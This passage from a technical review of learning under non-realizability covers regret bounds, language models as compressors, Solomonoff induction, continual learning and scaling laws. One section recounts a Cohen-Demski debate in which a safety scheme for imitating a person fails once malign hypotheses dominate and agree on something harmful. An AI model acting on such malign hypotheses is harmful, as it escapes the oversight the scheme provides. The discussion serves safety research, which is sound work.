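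Experience can't settle the matter either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one function on these 19 numbers. Each day brings a new number, and only creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. After three days, every survivor's function returns 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. But if all functions were equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. Selection produces learning only if some functions were more common than others to begin with. The same counting argument applies to a learner that has solved many earlier problems and must guess what the next one will be like.

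### What a rival has to know

Ebtekar and colleagues favour accessible predictors, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. The shorter the string needed to retrieve a piece of information, the more accessible it is. Someone with no library needs the full text of *Hamlet*, someone with an internet connection needs a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. A learner's information vantage point is everything it can consult. For an AI agent running on a computer, this includes its own code, the files on the disk and the web, but not next year's share prices.

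Accessibility breaks the tie between the two functions. Anyone can write down "every number goes to itself" before seeing an example, but specifying the cubic requires the numbers 4, 8 and 11, which are the data.

The formal definition uses a universal computer, which can run any program, and lets it read a string q that holds everything at the vantage point. The computer's program is generated by random coin flips. The predictor's probability for a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x. Short programs contribute most of the probability, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction, but here a short program can fetch a long one from q.

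Now let p be the complete code of some rival predictor, including any data built into it. The information that p holds about x is the amount by which access to p would help:

information in p about x = (log loss on x with access to q) − (log loss on x with access to both p and q)

The theorem then bounds the predictor's regret:

regret against the rival ≤ information in p about x + constant

The constant depends only on the choice of universal computer. The proof reuses the argument for mixtures. A universal predictor that can read p includes the rival among its experts at a fixed prior weight, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Letting it read q as well raises its loss by at most another constant. Removing its access to p then raises the loss by exactly the information in p about x, by definition.

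A rival predictor's irrelevant knowledge doesn't increase the bound. A rival could contain infinitely many random bits, making its code infinitely long, and the bound would still be small if those bits were unrelated to x.

The theorem places no restriction on x, which an adversary may choose. In the previous section's world, which always produces whichever bit the learner thinks less likely, the universal predictor loses at least n bits over n steps. A rival that predicts the same sequence perfectly must therefore contain about n bits of information about it, which is effectively a copy of the sequence. Kosoy objected that the learner's class lacks the true description of such a world, but on the competitive view this is not a defect, because no predictor could have done better without that information.

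But the universal predictor is incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any predictor a computer can run may fall infinitely far behind another that confidently forecasts the opposite and needs about the same computing time. They leave the trade-off between computing time and data to others. So the theorem describes an ideal, and the argument works only if real learners come reasonably close to it on the sequences they actually encounter.

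### Text models that compress pictures and speech

One way to test this is to give a trained network data of a kind it has never seen. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless compressor whose output is almost exactly as long as the predictor's total log loss in bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models trained mainly on text. With its weights unchanged, each model compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

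| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| LZMA2 (general-purpose) | 50.0 | 62.4 | 38.2 |

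(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. Its main table has the figures above, and so does a later review from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*.)

The small transformer more than doubles the size of the images and the speech, so it seems to have learned Wikipedia and little else. The large models must be picking up patterns from the 2,048 bytes they are given, as one would expect of a predictor with a broad class of hypotheses.

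Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so a compressed file that included them would be about 140 times as large as the original. This matters less here than it does for the claim that the network has found a short description of the data, because Ebtekar and colleagues suggest counting a pretrained model's weights as part of its vantage point, and the length of a description doesn't include what the learner already has.

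But the audio result mostly fails at higher bit depths. Earlier tests used 8-bit sound, which is too coarse for most listeners. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) extended them to 16 and 24 bits, and FLAC beat Llama 2 on 11 of its 12 sets of recordings. On 16-bit recordings from LibriSpeech, which Delétang and colleagues had used, Llama 2 shrank the files by a factor of 1.64 and FLAC by 1.74. On 24-bit commercial music, the factors were 1.07 for Llama 2 and 1.63 for FLAC.

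Networks that Long and colleagues trained on audio did much better. The best reached 2.11 on the LibriSpeech recordings and beat FLAC on most of the 16-bit sets, though FLAC did better at 24 bits, perhaps because the last few bits are mostly noise. A text model evidently has some usable hypotheses about sound, but they are far from the best that a network of its kind can represent.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

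Wan and Mei (2025) make a stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior, and that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) approximates Solomonoff induction. For any text x, they construct programs by combining the model, a compressed version of x, and instructions for decoding it. These programs contribute part of the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives to x. Training reduces the log loss, which shortens the compressed version and so increases the programs' contribution.

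This establishes only a rising lower bound. The other programs that print x may still hold most of the weight, in which case the model's forecasts could differ greatly from Solomonoff's.

Cole Wyeth, who had relied on the same idea himself, tried to refute it by experiment in 2025. He ran random programs for a limited time and collected 10,000 of their binary outputs. He then measured how well GPT-2 models trained on web text predicted each next digit. For comparison, he trained one transformer on outputs of this kind and fitted Markov models, which use only the last few digits.

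The specialised transformer did best by a small margin, and all the transformers easily beat the Markov models. These results did not refute the idea, but Wyeth had several doubts about them. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, except perhaps on long sequences. He trained the specialised transformer about a tenth as much as Google DeepMind had trained its own version, although his model's loss had nearly stopped improving. The whole project took a week. He could not tell whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work on these sequences. One reader suggested that even crude guesses would score fairly well if the model expressed them in something like a general programming language, where simple patterns take up exponentially more of the space.

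Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the claim. Log loss is lowest when a model's forecasts match the distribution of its training data, and nothing in that objective gives shorter programs more weight. They also consider compression a weak test, since a compressor can exploit repetition and uneven frequencies without finding the program that generated the data. The digits of pi are an extreme case, because a few lines of code can print them but an ordinary compressor can't distinguish them from random digits.

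In one experiment, each method received the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. A statistical compressor had a far lower log loss on the next bit than a small transformer, 0.81 against 6.89, yet both got only about 54% of the continuation right. Averaging over every rule that fitted the first 16 bits got 75%. Here, better compression did not make a method better at finding the rule. But the averaging method searched a list of 11,250 rules that included the true one, so the problem was realizable for it, which an agent in the open world can't count on.

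Zenil and colleagues' measurements on real language models are more relevant. They had 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a close relative of Laplace's rule that predicts using only how often each symbol has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a prior weight of 1/10 can fall behind it by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded this limit on its worst stream. The best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

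The limit of 3.32 bits is rather arbitrary, because Zenil and colleagues chose the weight behind it. A mixture that gave the code a weight of 1/1000 could trail it by 10 bits and still be a good mixture. Whether the gap stops growing is more informative. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit, as it would for a mixture, but kept growing for three others. The measurement also has a problem, because it discards any probability that a model gave to something other than the three digits. It discarded as much as 83% of one model's probability, and the models whose gaps levelled off were among those that lost the most.

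Even so, the median gap is 1.5 bits per digit, against a predictor that can be written in one line. This gap matters more to the competitive argument than whether language models should be called Solomonoff predictors. If low regret is the only guarantee, a model should at least predict about as well as the simplest predictors, and many of these models did not on unfavourable streams.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn some bounded version of Solomonoff induction, and deny only that training on log loss ensures it. Ebtekar and colleagues call their own evidence preliminary. They cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings produce functions that much narrower networks can also compute, which is a kind of bias towards simplicity. They leave open whether this bias extends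 to short programs in general and whether it survives practical training.

### A finite life and new hypotheses

The posterior of Laplace's rule oscillates forever when heads and tails alternate in blocks that double in length. This requires an endless sequence and a fixed set of hypotheses, and a real learner doesn't necessarily have either.

Michael Cohen and Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, argued about this in 2021. Cohen had proposed a safer way for a machine to imitate a person. The machine keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about what the person would do, acts when they all agree, and otherwise asks the person. A single benign hypothesis in the set can therefore block the malign ones. Cohen showed that if the true hypothesis is among those the machine can consider, it very probably stays in the set forever.

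Demski replied with the example of imitating Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and many other things. No hypothesis gets all of them right from the start. Suppose a benign hypothesis, Ted, is right about flowers, and a malign one, Jerry, is right about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes the focus of Sally's life, Ted makes so many bad predictions that it falls out of the top 100. If only malign hypotheses remain there, they can agree on something harmful. Without realizability, there is no limit to how much the rankings can swing, so no fixed number of top hypotheses is safe.

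Cohen answered that a real system runs for a finite time, so some hypothesis is best at the end. The weight on that hypothesis can't have fallen too low earlier, because it would have been hard for it to recover. He also expected any intelligent system to form new hypotheses. If one hypothesis explains Sally's relationship to butter and another explains her relationship to flowers, it is easy to make a third that explains both.

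The sequence of 0s in the previous section shows how much adding a hypothesis can help. Hypothesis A was exactly right about the even bits and B was nearly right about the odd ones, but a learner limited to those two kept losing about 1.2 bits per pair. A new hypothesis that used A's forecasts for the even bits and B's for the odd ones would lose only 0.15 bits per pair.

Cohen also argued that for every malign hypothesis that includes knowledge of butter, there should be a benign one that does too, so Sally's change of interests shouldn't favour either side. This assumes an exhaustive search through the reasonable hypotheses. Cohen acknowledged that a more efficient search might miss the benign version, and he did not claim to have a method that reliably includes it.

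Demski replied more broadly that problems in the theory tend to reappear in practice. The theoretical worry is whether a hypothesis can model the computer that runs it. The corresponding practical worry is whether a system's search will produce one model that is best overall or several that each contain different knowledge. He thought deep learning made the problem harder for Cohen's scheme, because gradient descent follows one hypothesis at a time and repeated training runs may produce much the same one. Cohen doubted that the learner's own computer was an important cause of what a human demonstrator does.

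Cohen is right that a learner can oscillate forever only if it runs forever. But the harm in Demski's story happens during one bad stretch of a finite run, and Laplace's rule also goes wrong within the first few dozen flips of the doubling blocks. New hypotheses help only if the learner generates them early enough to prevent the harm.

### Assumptions that engineers make true

Most machine learning avoids these troubles because engineers arrange for the assumptions to hold. *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, a short 2019 post, describes how. Researchers often assume that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, though people know this is false in the real world. But researchers usually collect a fixed dataset and split it at random into training and test sets, which makes the assumption true enough, whatever process produced the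 data.

Suppose a researcher tests an image classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen images that it did not train on. About 95% of the time, the measured error rate will be within one percentage point of the error rate on the whole collection the images came from. This estimate does not require a correct model of how the images came about, so it does not depend on realizability.

A leaky abstraction is a simplification that works until one of the details it hides starts to matter. The post traces the problems of embedded agency to reinforcement learning's idea of an agent, which is leaky because it assumes a clean boundary between agent and environment that doesn't exist in the world. The discussion under the post includes other examples, such as treating an agent's interventions as uncaused or assuming that a sealed box lets no information out.

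A random split offers protection only for data drawn from the same dataset. A coding agent may read files it wrote earlier, which are not a random sample of its training data. The post recommends research on enforcing the assumptions, because the ways they fail are poorly understood. It also recommends building test settings in which they can fail, so that researchers can study the results.

### What the view must show

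Low regret is useful only if the class of predictors is rich, and the audio results show that even a very broad class can do poorly in a particular field.

Training also has to find the best member of the class, or something close to it. The proof that training on log loss yields a Bayesian mixture assumes that it does. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* lists limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimisation as separate reasons why real networks fall short. It also reports that transformers closely matched an exact Bayesian predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, their training length, but failed badly on sequences of 1,024, where the exact predictor still performed well. Singular learning theory is one attempt to explain which solutions training favours.

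Good predictions must then lead to good behaviour, and Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem, like other bounds on log loss, does not guarantee that they will. Even an agent that knows what to do may not do it. The Google DeepMind review describes tests in which the leading language models of the time could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but failed to play that way.

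## The case that the world always outgrows the agent

On any sequence of flips, Laplace's rule does nearly as well as the best fixed coin, but on the doubling blocks even the best fixed coin predicts poorly. Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, think real agents are nearly always in this position. In their view, no hypothesis an agent can hold is good enough to settle on, so the agent should keep learning for as long as it acts.

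### A world full of other agents

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call this idea the big world hypothesis in a 2024 paper. They hold that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, summarizes Javed as saying in an earlier talk that such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. This goes further than Demski and Garrabrant's claim that an agent can't hold an exact model of its world, because acting well doesn't always require an exact model. For example, a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe without modeling its opponent's brain.

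In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton called the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent's approximations will therefore be severe, and the best it can do is tune them to the part of the world it is currently in. When it moves to another part, it has to learn again.

Javed and Sutton argue that more computing power won't close the gap between an agent and the world, because it also makes the world more complex. If an agent shares the world with 999 others of its own size and they all double in size, each still makes up only a thousandth of the total. The argument has less force where other agents don't matter. Proteins fold in the same way however many computers there are, so a network might eventually become large enough for that problem.

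Others expect more from scale. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", according to which deep networks will keep converging towards a shared statistical model of reality.

### Tracking a target instead of converging

A learner converges if its hypothesis settles down as data accumulate, and it tracks if it keeps changing its hypothesis to fit recent data. The doubling blocks show how much tracking can help. One tracking forecaster gives each side a probability of 1/2 on the first flip, then always gives 0.9 to whichever side came up last. At any moment it is using a single coin, as Laplace's rule does, but it changes coins when the other side comes up.

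The first 1,023 flips form ten blocks, so the side changes nine times. Each change costs this forecaster log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and each of the 1,013 repeats costs 0.152 bits. With one bit for the first flip, the total is

1 + 9 × 3.32 + 1,013 × 0.152 ≈ 185 bits.

The best fixed coin loses about 939 bits on the same flips. No single coin matches the whole sequence, though each block has a coin that nearly matches it.

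Tracking helps only if the recent past resembles the near future. On flips of a fair coin, the same forecaster would lose about 1.7 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a constant forecast of one half. On alternating flips, it would lose 3.3 bits per flip.

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat any converging method even when the world's rules don't change. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes the experiments in detail. In one, an agent wanders at random among twenty positions, ten black and ten white. Now and then it looks at the colour of its position, which it has to forecast using only one adjustable number.

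The best constant forecast is one half, which loses one bit per look. With well-chosen step sizes, a tracker that shifted its forecast towards each new observation lost 0.14 bits per look when it looked on 80% of steps. It lost 0.65 bits per look when it looked on 20% of steps and its last observation was therefore usually older. When the step sizes were too large, the tracker became overconfident and did worse than the constant forecast.

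Koop also tested two programs that played Go on a 5×5 board. The converging program played 250,000 games against itself before each match and then stopped learning. The tracking program began each match untrained, and before every move it learned from 10,000 simulated games that started at the current position. It won between 62.5% and 86.5% of the games, depending on how detailed a board description both programs used, and it needed less than half the computing time. On a board this small, a move to the centre is usually good, so the converging program gave it a high value even in positions where a corner move would win. The tracking program only had to learn which moves were good in the current game.

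### An agent simulated by its own world

Earlier work on the hypothesis often imposed a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger!* that such limits can be arbitrary and may prevent researchers from benefiting from larger agents. They instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the world.

Their model of the world can run any computer program, and each part of it changes according to the same local rule, which depends only on the parts nearby. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in this world is a finite group of cells. Some receive inputs, some produce outputs and the rest hold the agent's internal state, including whatever it has learned. The same rule updates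 the agent's cells and the rest of the grid.

This agent is inherently limited because a finite group of cells has finitely many states. An agent with 20 two-coloured cells for its internal state has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within about a million steps, so it can never produce some sequences of behaviour. A bigger agent can produce more sequences, but it is still a finite part of an infinite grid.

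This proves that every embedded agent has a limit, but not that the limit matters for any particular task. To connect the limit with learning, Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal called interactivity. They measure the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and define

interactivity = (complexity of future behaviour) − (complexity of future behaviour, given past behaviour).

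Behaviour here includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that outputs 0 forever scores almost nothing because its future is simple, and so does one that outputs coin flips, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its score.

They propose that this score measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, but admit that this is speculative. A simple counterexample is an agent that never learns anything and just repeats the same 1,000 stored random bits forever. It scores about 1,000 because the string takes a long program to print from scratch but a very short one to copy from past output.

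Nobody can compute the exact measure, so their experiments use a different one, based on prediction errors. It compares two copies of the agent's predictor on the same future, one frozen now and the other still learning. The agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's, so errors of 50 and 10 give a score of 40. They prove that an agent pursuing this score does worse if it stops learning. But this follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy and scores zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as fixing software, must keep learning.

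In the experiments, the agent observes only its own actions, so it has to generate behaviour that its predictor can learn but hasn't learned yet. Deep networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, soon collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks maintained their scores by producing a slowly shifting wave. Adding layers to them helped a lot, while widening them helped slightly.

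A deep linear network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has. The deep linear networks therefore did better with a smaller hypothesis class, apparently because they could keep changing. But the task is artificial, and the predictor was linear in every run, which may have favoured linear policies.

### Whether deep networks can keep learning

If agents must keep learning, their networks must remain able to learn new things. A decline in this ability is called loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before.

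Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in succession, each to distinguish two kinds of object. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear network or worse. A simulated ant learning to walk improved for about 3 million time steps, and then its performance collapsed, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. A penalty on large weights largely preserved plasticity, as did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values.

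These networks were small by current standards, and the decline is much milder in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

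At first, further training helped most of the models learn Vietnamese faster. By the end, every model had begun to learn it more slowly than at its best, though the effect was fairly small. The larger the model, the later this decline set in. The fitted law is

tasks before the decline begins = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of parameters)^0.83.

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. None of the internal changes the researchers measured, such as inactive units or growing weights, fully explained the decline.

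For a model with a billion parameters, the law predicts that the decline will begin after 1.8 trillion tokens, which roughly agrees with an earlier result on a larger model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens ended up 2 to 3% worse on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning.

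They found that the longer a model had trained, the more a weight change of a given size damaged its existing abilities. This explanation involves forgetting as well as plasticity, so the agreement with the fitted law may be partly a coincidence. They saw no such decline in OLMo-7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and the law predicts one at about 9 trillion for a model of that size.

Some models have already trained past the point where the law predicts that learning begins to slow. Springer and colleagues mention that Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, while its predicted point is roughly 9 or 10 trillion. But the law does not predict when learning stops.

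Pretraining may also help a model more than the resulting loss of plasticity hurts it. *FIRE* (2026) describes tests on a language model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained first on a small collection of text and then on a much larger one. Longer training on the small collection made the loss of plasticity worse. Yet resetting all the weights before the second stage did not produce a better model than leaving them alone. A partial adjustment worked better.

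### Frozen weights and changing memory

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before they release it. Sutton thinks it is absurd to expect expertise from a system that no longer learns. His interviewer objected that language models do learn in a sense, because they remember facts about their users and adapt to the text in their context. Perhaps the weights should hold the skills that every user needs, and the context should hold what is particular to one user.

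The arithmetic of tracking supports this objection. The forecaster that lost only 185 bits on the doubling blocks follows a fixed rule of giving probability 0.9 to whichever side came up last. A network with frozen weights could apply that rule to the flips in its prompt. Tracking requires something in the agent to change, but that can be a memory rather than the weights. In Lewandowski and colleagues' formal model, too, a file of notes could be part of an agent's internal state. An agent that can search files and the web also doesn't have to store everything it might need, so the size of its network limits it less than the big world hypothesis suggests.

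Koop's thesis includes a result that supports combining the two kinds of memory. David Silver tested three versions of a Go program against the open-source program GnuGo at its weakest setting. The version with only long-term parameters, learned in advance, won 5% of its games. The version with only short-term parameters, learned during play, won 18%, and the version with both won 32%. This resembles the interviewer's proposed division of labour, except that the short-term memory consisted of weights that the program kept training.

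Javed replied that context is useful but agents still need to update their weights. He described people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. He thinks AI systems need the same ability to replace something that was true for twenty years and no longer is. How much of this a frozen network could do from context depends on what its training prepared it for.

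Developers sometimes update the weights of deployed systems. Javed acknowledged that the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from many users, which he counted as an inefficient kind of continual learning. Updating a model on data from one person as it arrives tends to destroy what the model learned earlier. Sutton believes that better algorithms can prevent this, for example by learning a separate step size for each weight. Developers can also train a new network from scratch on both old and new data, which avoids loss of plasticity but is expensive.

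The big world hypothesis therefore matters most for whatever an agent must learn between updates and cannot pick up from its context. An agent that maintains a company's software can read much of what changes from week to week, such as new files and new decisions. A programming language built on unfamiliar ideas would be a harder test, because the agent might still use the language poorly after reading the manual.

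## Do larger networks come close to containing the true process?

Javed and Sutton expect the world to remain far larger than any agent, but language models have become steadily better at predicting text as developers have made them larger. If this progress eventually brings the true process into the weight-level learner's hypothesis class, non-realizability will be temporary. The most precise evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's log loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on.

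### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the log loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts

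L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token.

The network's limited size seems to add only 0.08 nats per token to its loss, half as much as its limited training data adds. This looks like encouraging evidence that scale could solve the problem of non-realizability.

But these figures are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published plot and fitted the same formula again. They found E = 1.82, higher than the original estimate, mainly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With their constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats, almost the same as before, but its distance from E falls from 0.25 nats to 0.16. The two estimates of E differ by more than the entire estimated increase in loss from the network's limited size.

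Scaling laws still forecast well. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to transformers with up to about a billion parameters, and it predicted the loss of a 32-billion-parameter model to within 1.7%. Researchers are still revising the formula, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that extrapolates more accurately in most of its tests.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to estimate a loss floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638. The difference adds up to 44 bits over a 1,000-byte passage, so a predictor at the floor would give a typical passage of that length about 20 trillion times the probability that Kimi-K2-Base gives it. But the estimate is uncertain enough that the paper also tries a floor equal to Kimi-K2-Base's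 loss, which would leave no room for improvement.

### Two quantities in one constant

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", which is the loss from predicting with the true probabilities. They treat the transformers of a given size as a small subset of all possible predictors, and A/N^α as the extra loss of the best transformer in that subset. On their account, the problem isn't realizable at any finite size. They assume only that the extra loss vanishes as networks grow. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) explicitly makes the same assumption for images, and infers that an infinitely large model could match the data distribution exactly.

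The assumption may be false. Any predictor's expected loss is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the truth to the predictor. Suppose that networks of some architecture can never get closer to the truth than a certain divergence, however large they are. Their loss will then level off at

E = entropy of the data + smallest divergence the architecture can reach.

A loss curve shows only the sum of entropy and divergence. The curve would be the same whether an E of 1.69 nats were all entropy or 1.2 nats of entropy and 0.49 nats of divergence.

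Extrapolating a smooth loss curve can overstate the randomness in a sequence. On strictly alternating flips, which contain no randomness, Laplace's rule has an average loss of 1.005 bits per flip over the first 1,000 flips and 1.0006 over the first 10,000. Extrapolating this curve would suggest one bit of unavoidable randomness per flip, but that whole bit is the divergence from the truth to the nearest coin.

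Something similar can happen with networks. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on web text with a context window of at most 100 tokens. Fitting the usual formula to their losses gave E = 2.80 nats. These networks can't use text from before the window, so E includes any loss that the earlier text would have helped them avoid. From other fits to the same collection of text, Barkeshli and colleagues roughly estimated the entropy at 3.18 nats.

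Smooth power laws also appeared when transformers learned random walks on graphs, where the true process is a table of the probabilities of moving from each point to the next, which a network can store. Power laws therefore appear both when a network can represent the true process and when it presumably can't, so finding one doesn't show that a problem is realizable.

Barkeshli and colleagues add that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true generative model of language exists. Drawing pages at random from a fixed archive does define a true process, but its entropy is a property of that archive and sampling method.

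### How to separate noise from error

No predictor can have an expected loss below the entropy, so a model that beat a fitted E on the same real text would prove that E is too high. If no model has beaten E, it could still be too high, because every model so far might have missed the same pattern. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) call accurate entropy estimates from ordinary language models computationally infeasible at present. They propose estimating the entropy token by token with a different architecture, but those estimates still depend on how well a trained model predicts.

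Researchers can also compare architectures on the same data. If one levels off at a higher loss than another, its E must include at least that difference in avoidable error. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid of the two under matched conditions. When they fitted all three with the same exponents, E was 1.55 for the transformer, 1.58 for the hybrid and 1.61 for the recurrent network. When they let the exponents vary, the recurrent network's E fell to 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.75), below the hybrid's 1.60. They found no clear evidence that architecture affects E. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) warns that separately fitted floors can absorb differences specific to the range of sizes tested. Even equal floors wouldn't rule out avoidable error, because different architectures can miss the same structure in the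 data.

Synthetic data allow a cleaner test because researchers who write the generating process can calculate its entropy. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) uses data in which several random strings map to each target string. Each string determines its target, but if eight strings share each target, the entropy of the string given the target is log 8, or 2.08 nats. A network whose loss levelled off at 2.30 nats would have 0.22 nats of error that more training hadn't removed.

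*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses an artificial language of 1,024 tokens whose next-token probabilities a small transformer can represent exactly. Any remaining gap could come from limited data or from training that fails to find the exact solution, but not from a limited hypothesis class. Such experiments can measure the two parts of E separately, but only for processes simple enough for someone to write down.

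### Fitting random labels

A network is overparameterized if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones, and standard overparameterized image classifiers still learned to reproduce them perfectly. This flexibility doesn't guarantee that the functions such networks can represent include the true process.

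But the result concerns a finite sample, and a perfect fit to a sample does not show whether the class contains the true process. With random labels and ten categories, the right forecast for a new image is a probability of 1/10 for each category. Any of these classifiers can output that forecast, so the class does contain the true process. Training instead produced a network that had memorised the sample and made confident guesses about new images, nine in ten of them wrong.

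Large language models usually cannot lower their training loss much by memorising. Chinchilla, for example, could not because it trained on 20 tokens for every parameter and saw most of its text about once. Hoffmann and colleagues treat their training losses as unbiased estimates of the loss on new text.

Neural networks are flexible enough to memorise noise, so it remains puzzling that they generalise at all. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that they do so through a soft preference for simplicity. The class of functions they can represent excludes very little, but the learner favours simple functions among those that fit the data.

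A toy Bayesian learner puts half its prior weight on one simple rule for yes/no labels and spreads the other half evenly over every possible labelling. If ten labels in a row follow the rule, the odds in its favour are 1,024 to 1, and the learner predicts the next label with near certainty. If the labels are random, the rule soon fails. Some of the other labellings still fit the sample perfectly, but together they give yes and no equal probability for the next label.

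This learner does well because the rule it favours happens to be correct. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a universal class with a soft preference can fit any data it is given, but the fit carries over to new data only if the preference suits the problem. Enlarging a network's class makes it more likely to include something close to the true process, but also makes performance on new data depend more on the preference.

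### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Universal approximation theorems show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes if the layer is wide enough, but they don't guarantee that the necessary width is practical. For example, a large enough network could store the right forecast for every possible context, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ contexts.

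In that sense the gap between the network and the true process may vanish at infinite size, at least for predictions from the last 100 tokens, but this is irrelevant to any network that could exist. A curve fitted to practical networks may seem to level off long before the gap closes, and its E would then include whatever those networks fail to learn.

A more useful question is which processes a network can represent compactly, for inputs of any length. Merrill and colleagues summarise results showing that transformers with a fixed number of layers, when they predict the next token directly, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and moderate width whose components can take majority votes. If a standard conjecture holds, TC⁰ excludes many problems that must be solved step by step.

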